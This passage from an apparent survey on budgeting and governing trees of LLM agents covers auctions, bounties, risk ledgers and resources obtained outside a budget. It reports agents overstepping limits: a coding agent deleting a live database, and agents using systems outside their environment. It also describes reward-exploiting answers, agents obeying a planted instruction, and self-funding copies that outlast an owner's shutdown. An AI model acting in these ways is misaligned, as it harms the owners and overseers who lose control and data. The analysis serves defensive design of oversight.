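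Bidders can submit a plan instead of a forecast. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four models of different sizes wrote short plans for 753 search and coding tasks. The system scored each plan for likely value and cost and gave the task to the winner. This cut total costs by 35 percent compared with always using the largest model, and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Fradkin and Krishnan object that this isn't a real market, because the agents don't price their own work. The estimated cost also depends on the plan's length, so an agent could improve its chances of winning by writing a shorter plan.

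Collecting bids requires extra model calls. In the auction that *Agora* (2026) describes, every eligible agent reports how confident it is about every task, so 20 tasks and 10 eligible agents require 200 extra calls.

### A market where agents resell their work

The strongest results come from *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026). As in the Hayek machine, agents buy an unfinished task, work on it and resell it. The language models only work on the tasks, while a small separate network for each agent handles the bidding. This network learns from the agent's profits and losses how much a task is worth and how far below that value to bid.

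In one test, eight agents searched four separate collections of documents, with two agents competing over each collection, and another agent wrote the answers.

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| One agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |
| Market, small model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Market, small model, different learning method for bids | 40.0% | 0.053 cents |

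The market nearly matched the large model at about a tenth of the cost. But its bidders had learned from many earlier tasks, while the single agents had no training on them, so some of the gain may come from practice. How the bidders learned mattered more than the market. With a standard learning method, they bid too low as competition increased, and the market did worse than a single agent.

The results were more modest on other tasks. On competition mathematics, auctioning each further step of checking or correction yielded 74.8 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when a prompted model made the same decisions. On questions that required combining facts from two documents, the market matched a single agent's accuracy of about 85 percent but cost eight times as much, mostly because a central model had to assess the agents before each auction.

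Competition was essential in Gemp and colleagues' simulated chain of translations. When each step had only one possible buyer, that buyer learned to offer almost nothing, so the agent before it couldn't cover its costs and dropped out, and the failure spread back along the chain. With four competitors at each step, every bidding method worked. In many agent trees, a parent starts one specialist for each job, which is the arrangement that failed. The design also handles only one step at a time, so it can't yet coordinate children that work in parallel.

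### EpochX

*EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where people and agents post tasks for each other. The requester attaches a bounty in credits, which the platform locks and releases only if the requester accepts the result. Whoever claims the task can delegate parts of it by posting subtasks with their own bounties. The subtask bounties follow the conservation rule, and whoever claims a subtask can divide its bounty again.

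In one real task, a requester offered 50 credits for two promotional videos for EpochX. The solver searched the marketplace for existing tools and chose one that makes short videos with code. It adapted the tool and delivered a 58-second video, a 30-second video and the source code. The requester approved them, and the platform paid the bounty. The adapted tool then became available to others, and its creator can earn credits when they use it.

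Wang and colleagues report no overall figures, such as the number of tasks, the share accepted or the average cost. None of their cases gives figures for delegated bounties, so there is no evidence yet on how budgets work when they pass through several levels. Zhu and Wang add that the paper doesn't establish what happens when messages arrive twice or payments settle late.

A bounty also differs from a budget in that it caps what the requester pays, but not the tokens the solver uses. If a solver gets stuck in a loop on a 50-credit task, the requester pays at most 50 credits, and the solver's owner pays for the tokens used in the loop.

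### Padded requests and payment on acceptance

Agents exploited the rules in two of these studies. Gemp and colleagues' bidders learned, as expected, to offer less than a task was worth to them. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on rewards without first training it on examples, it either answered "impossible" every time or gave invalid answers that exploited the scoring. Most other worries about incentives are so far only arguments, although people in similar systems have behaved in the ways described.

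Agents might pad their requests. Suppose a child agent usually needs 40,000 tokens but needs 120,000 one time in ten. If it fails when it runs out and loses nothing by returning the excess, it does best to request 120,000 every time. Ten such children would reserve 1.2 million tokens and use about 480,000 on average. Language models have so far underestimated their needs, but those forecasts had no consequences for them. A model rewarded in training for finishing its tasks could learn to pad, as Google's teams did with their quotas.

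A charge for unused budget would discourage padding, but only if the child has some reason to value credits. At one credit per 10,000 unused tokens, asking for 120,000 tokens costs the child 7.2 credits on average and raises its chance of finishing by 10 percentage points, so it should pad only if finishing is worth more than 72 credits.

Payment on acceptance only partly protects a requester against a low bid followed by poor work. Suppose a task pays 10 credits. Careful work costs the solver 8 and has a 95 percent chance of acceptance, so it earns 1.5 on average. Careless work costs 1 and has a 30 percent chance, so it earns 2. If the solver must also pay 2 credits for each rejection, careful work earns 1.4 and careless work only 0.6. So far, the low bids in experiments have come from overconfidence and learned bargaining. Nobody has shown agents bidding low while planning to do careless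 work, but an auction would favour those bids too, because it doesn't distinguish between the reasons for a low bid.

Reputation is another possible deterrent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models it as capital that an agent might fear to lose. Reputation gives little protection within a tree, though, because a parent may start a child for one job and never use it again.

A solver whose pay depends on a judge also has a reason to please the judge. In another EpochX case, a requester rejected a paper on Japanese trade unions for thin research, weak-looking charts and incomplete discussion. The solver submitted a revision of about 12,000 words with more analysis and redesigned charts, and the requester accepted it. The revision may well have been better, but Wang and colleagues don't report any independent check of its accuracy.

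The judge can cheat too. A requester who sees the work before paying could reject it and use it anyway. A parent in an agent tree has the same incentive if it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out. If the judge is a separate agent, the solver could offer it a share of the bounty, like the kickbacks that worried Miller and Drexler.

Gemp and colleagues leave collusion to future work, but their translation test indicates how much damage it could do. A cartel of buyers, like the one imagined earlier for the Hayek machine, would act like the single buyer that caused the chain to fail. No one has tested whether language-model agents would form a cartel in this market. The agents in a tree often run on the same model and can exchange messages, so they may collude more easily than strangers would.

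## Harm and resources outside the budget: a risk ledger for agent trees

An agent can do serious damage with an action that uses little of its budget. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the working database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), this took a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent had run into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment, and it guessed that deleting a storage volume would affect only that environment. A token budget could not have prevented this call without also stopping the agent from doing any work.

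Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data within days. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but a call from a program deleted a volume at once. Railway has since closed that gap. A delay works well for deletions, but it doesn't help once a password has leaked.

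### How small risks multiply

Suppose each of n agents holds authority to take irreversible actions, and each has an independent chance p of making an irreversible error. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 percent, ten such agents have about a 1 percent chance of at least one error, and 1,000 have a 63 percent chance. To reduce the larger group's chance to 1 percent, p would have to fall to about 0.001 percent.

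Giving fewer agents authority may be easier. If only ten of the 1,000 can affect the outside world, the chance is 1 percent again, and the other 990 can still read, plan and write drafts.

### Granting authority late

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, develops this idea into a ledger for risk. (This is Molly Wang of Imperial Business School in London.) The owner defines a catastrophe, such as customer data leaving the company, and sets δ, the highest acceptable chance that the tree as a whole causes one. The root holds δ as a budget, and the tree spends it like this:

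1. Every agent starts in a sandbox, where outside controls make the catastrophe impossible. A coding agent might work on a copy of the code with no network access. Agents there can start as many others as their compute budget allows, without using any of δ.
2. An agent that wants to do something that could cause the catastrophe, such as deploying code or reading a secret, sends a request to a gateway, which Wang calls the governor.
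3. The governor records the details of the request so that the agent can't change them later. It rejects the request, or asks a person to narrow it, if it breaks a fixed rule.
4. The governor sets a charge, which is an upper limit on the chance that this action causes the catastrophe, given everything known so far.
5. If the charge is more than what remains of δ, the governor refuses the request or asks for a narrower one. Otherwise it deducts the charge and allows the action once.

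Here is an example with a δ of 1 percent.

| Request | Charge | Decision | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy a tested patch | 0.4% | Allowed | 0.6% |
| Read a production password | 0.3% | Allowed | 0.3% |
| Reorganise the live database | 0.5% | Refused | 0.3% |
| Change one table after a backup | 0.2% | Allowed | 0.1% |

Unlike a token reservation, a risk charge doesn't shrink at settlement, even if the action turns out to be harmless. If the governor refunded the charge after every harmless action, an agent could keep taking actions with a 0.1 percent chance of harm until one caused harm. A retry needs a new charge, and so does a request that a person has approved.

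A parent can also pass part of its risk budget to its children, under the same conservation rule as for tokens.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes a catastrophe, and aᵢ the charge for it. Wang proves that if

P(Hᵢ | everything known before approval) ≤ aᵢ for every i, and a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ,

then the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most δ. The proof is short, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The result holds for a tree of any size or shape, even if agents decide along the way which others to start, and the errors don't have to be independent. With charges of 0.1 percent and a δ of 1 percent, the tree can take ten risky actions, whether it contains 13 agents or 781.

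The guarantee fails if an action bypasses the governor, if the owner's definition of catastrophe leaves out a serious harm, or if the sandbox leaks. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but it could delete live data from there, so it wasn't in a sandbox in Wang's sense.

The hardest condition to meet is that every charge must be high enough given everything known, including why the parent chose that request. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half each have a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that can't tell them apart rates every request at 0.1 percent, which is right on average. But parents may handle the easy cases inside the sandbox and send only the difficult ones to the governor. If the difficult requests are exactly the dangerous ones, each request that arrives has a true risk of 0.2 percent. Ten approvals then use up a δ of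 1 percent while creating a risk of about 2 percent.

### When authority spreads through the tree

Wang also models a tree in which agents with authority lead to more agents with authority. Each one starts m sandboxed agents on average, and a fraction s of them later receive authority. The average number of new agents with authority per existing one is therefore

R = m × s

The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree. (The middle figure in the last column comes from Wang's equation for the model.)

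| R | If each agent's risk is 0.5% | If each agent's risk is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When R is 0.6, the tree has an average of 2.5 agents with authority, counting the root, and making each agent safer lowers the total risk in proportion. When R is 1.4, making each agent 500 times safer barely lowers the total risk, because about half of such trees never stop growing, and in an endless tree even a tiny risk per agent eventually causes a catastrophe.

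Real trees are finite, and an ordinary compute budget limits their size. If the budget allows at most 100 agents and each has a 0.001 percent risk, the total risk can't exceed 0.1 percent, whatever R is. The model is more useful as a warning sign. An owner whose agents each start three others should worry if more than a third of those go on to receive authority.

Wang's other experiment compares charging for risk when an agent starts with charging when it acts. A program simulated 200,000 cases in which a parent picks the best-looking of several candidates. It used half the cases to choose the number of candidates and the other half to test that choice. With a risk budget of 5 percent and a charge of 1 percent, charging at the start allowed only five candidates, while charging for the action allowed any number, and 14 was best. After subtracting the cost of the extra candidates, the average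 result was 5.75 percent better with 14 than with five.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to charging at the start, because the rule tested never returned the charge for a discarded candidate. A system that returns it, as token escrow does, could have tried more than five candidates by discarding some along the way. Neither experiment involved language models, and Wang warns that they don't estimate the safety of real agents.

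### Who estimates the risk

In Wang's method, an agent can't approve its own request, but Wang doesn't explain how the governor should arrive at a charge like 0.4 percent. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) prices each action before the agent takes it, as an insurer would, and deducts the price from a reserve. This also works only if someone can estimate the risk.

To be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below 0.1 percent, an owner needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials must resemble the requests that will reach the governor, and a new model or tool may require repeating them.

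Charging for each action separately can also miss dangerous combinations. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which one child can read sensitive data and another can send data to an outside address. Each permission might look harmless, but together they allow a leak. Zhu and Wang therefore require one valid grant to cover the complete action, including the data's source and destination. As with their escrow protocol, the guarantee applies only to actions that pass through the gateways.

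Correlated errors cause a different problem. Suppose 1,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that they all make an error, and otherwise none does. The chance of at least one error is then 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent if each agent had an independent 0.1 percent chance, but any failure produces 1,000 errors at once. Wang's ledger limits the chance of at least one catastrophe, so it doesn't distinguish between one leak and a thousand. A shared flaw also sets a minimum charge. If there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe the first time any agent acts, the charge for the first action must be at least 2 percent, so a δ of 1 percent would permit no actions.

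### A ledger in dollars

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) measures the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. In its simulation, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses per day. When a supplier sends out a price alert, many of the agents decide to buy at once.

If an order goes wrong, the company recovers about 75 percent of the money on average. The ledger charges each order 52 percent of its value, a loss that only one order in 20 would exceed. A $10,000 order therefore uses $5,200 of the budget, although the average loss is $2,500. The system checks the charge against the budgets of the agent, its project and the whole company, and refuses the order if any of them would run out.

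Without the ledger, every order stayed within its own limit, but the total loss exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the total loss was 48 times the limit. With the ledger and correct charges, no run exceeded the limit. A circuit breaker that stopped all buying once losses reached the limit did worse than the ledger. When its loss figures arrived late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. Spending alerts are also weakened by late data.

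Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then made the charges wrong in several ways.

| Problem with the charges | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Agents label final payments as refundable | 77% |
| The alert also cuts the average recovery to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the system corrects the charges a tenth of the way through the rush | 39% |

Correcting the charges a fifth of the way through was no better than not correcting them. Charges that were four times too high blocked 95 percent of the proposed spending. That is a serious drawback, but the owner will notice it, whereas charges that are too low cause no visible trouble until losses arrive. It is therefore safer to start high and lower the charges as evidence comes in. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system charges any action it doesn't recognise at the highest rate that could apply.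 It also takes each action's type from the tool that carries it out, since an agent could mislabel a payment.

The ledger's protection has a drawback even when the charges are correct. During the rush, the ledger let through only 14 percent of the orders, and ordinary orders then had to wait until the budget was renewed.

Real agents seem to make the same mistakes together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public agent tests. In one test, agents doing different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84 percent of them took the same outside action. An owner who adds up the risks of such agents as if they were independent will badly underestimate the harm on the worst day.

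### Resources that never reach the meter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents used systems outside their assigned environment, according to the nonprofit evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A budget can count only what passes through its gateway. Suppose a tree has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, and one of its agents gains access to somebody else's machine that runs an open model at 50 tokens a second. That machine produces 4.3 million tokens a day, more than four times the budget, but the tree's ledger records none of them and still balances. Tightening the budget would not help, and might make the outside machine more useful to the agent.

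The gateway therefore has to cover every way of getting resources, including model calls, network connections, passwords and payment methods. Blocking everything except specific permitted services is safer than blocking only known dangers, because nobody can list all the places where an agent might find computing power.

### Income from outside

Money can also come in from outside. The conservation rule forbids creating budget below the root, but a customer who pays one of the agents adds real money at that level. A tree that has $1,000 and costs $50 a day to run stops after 20 days if it receives no more money. With an income of $30 a day, it lasts 50 days. With $50 a day, it can run indefinitely, and its owner can no longer stop it just by ending the funding. Under the agoric designs, such a tree would have counted as a success because its income covers its costs.

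Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected income covers the cost of model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They know of no agent that fully sustains itself yet, but they argue that one could do so by making a profit in a single kind of work, or only some of the time.

Even small earnings might be enough to cover an agent's running costs. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. Payment services are also making it easier for agents to earn. In November 2026 Visa launched an experimental wallet that lets agents earn digital currency for creative tasks (Faisal, 2026, *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins*). *The Agent Economy* (2026)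 proposes that agents use their own funds to rent processors, buy model calls and hire other agents.

Donations have the same effect as earnings. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*). When he asked what it needed, the chatbot requested "a CPU to call my own" and a reserve in case it could no longer earn money, according to *Permissionless Funding* (International Business Times).

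An owner can keep control by sending all income to an account that the agents can't spend from and issuing new budget from the root. Qu and colleagues describe a weaker version, in which all copies of an agent share one wallet and the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer loses that power. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come first, because developers want a share of the profits.

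An owner who controls the machines can still shut down an agent that has plenty of money, but not the copies it has paid to run on other companies' servers. According to Qu and colleagues, the copies persist if they start new ones faster than existing ones are shut down. Suppose each copy makes a profit of $10 a day and needs $300 to start another, so it can start one every 30 days. If hosting companies find and remove a copy after 20 days on average, the copies gradually die out, but if it takes them 60 days, the number grows. The tree's size then depends on how quickly hosting companies remove copies, rather than on any budget its first owner set.
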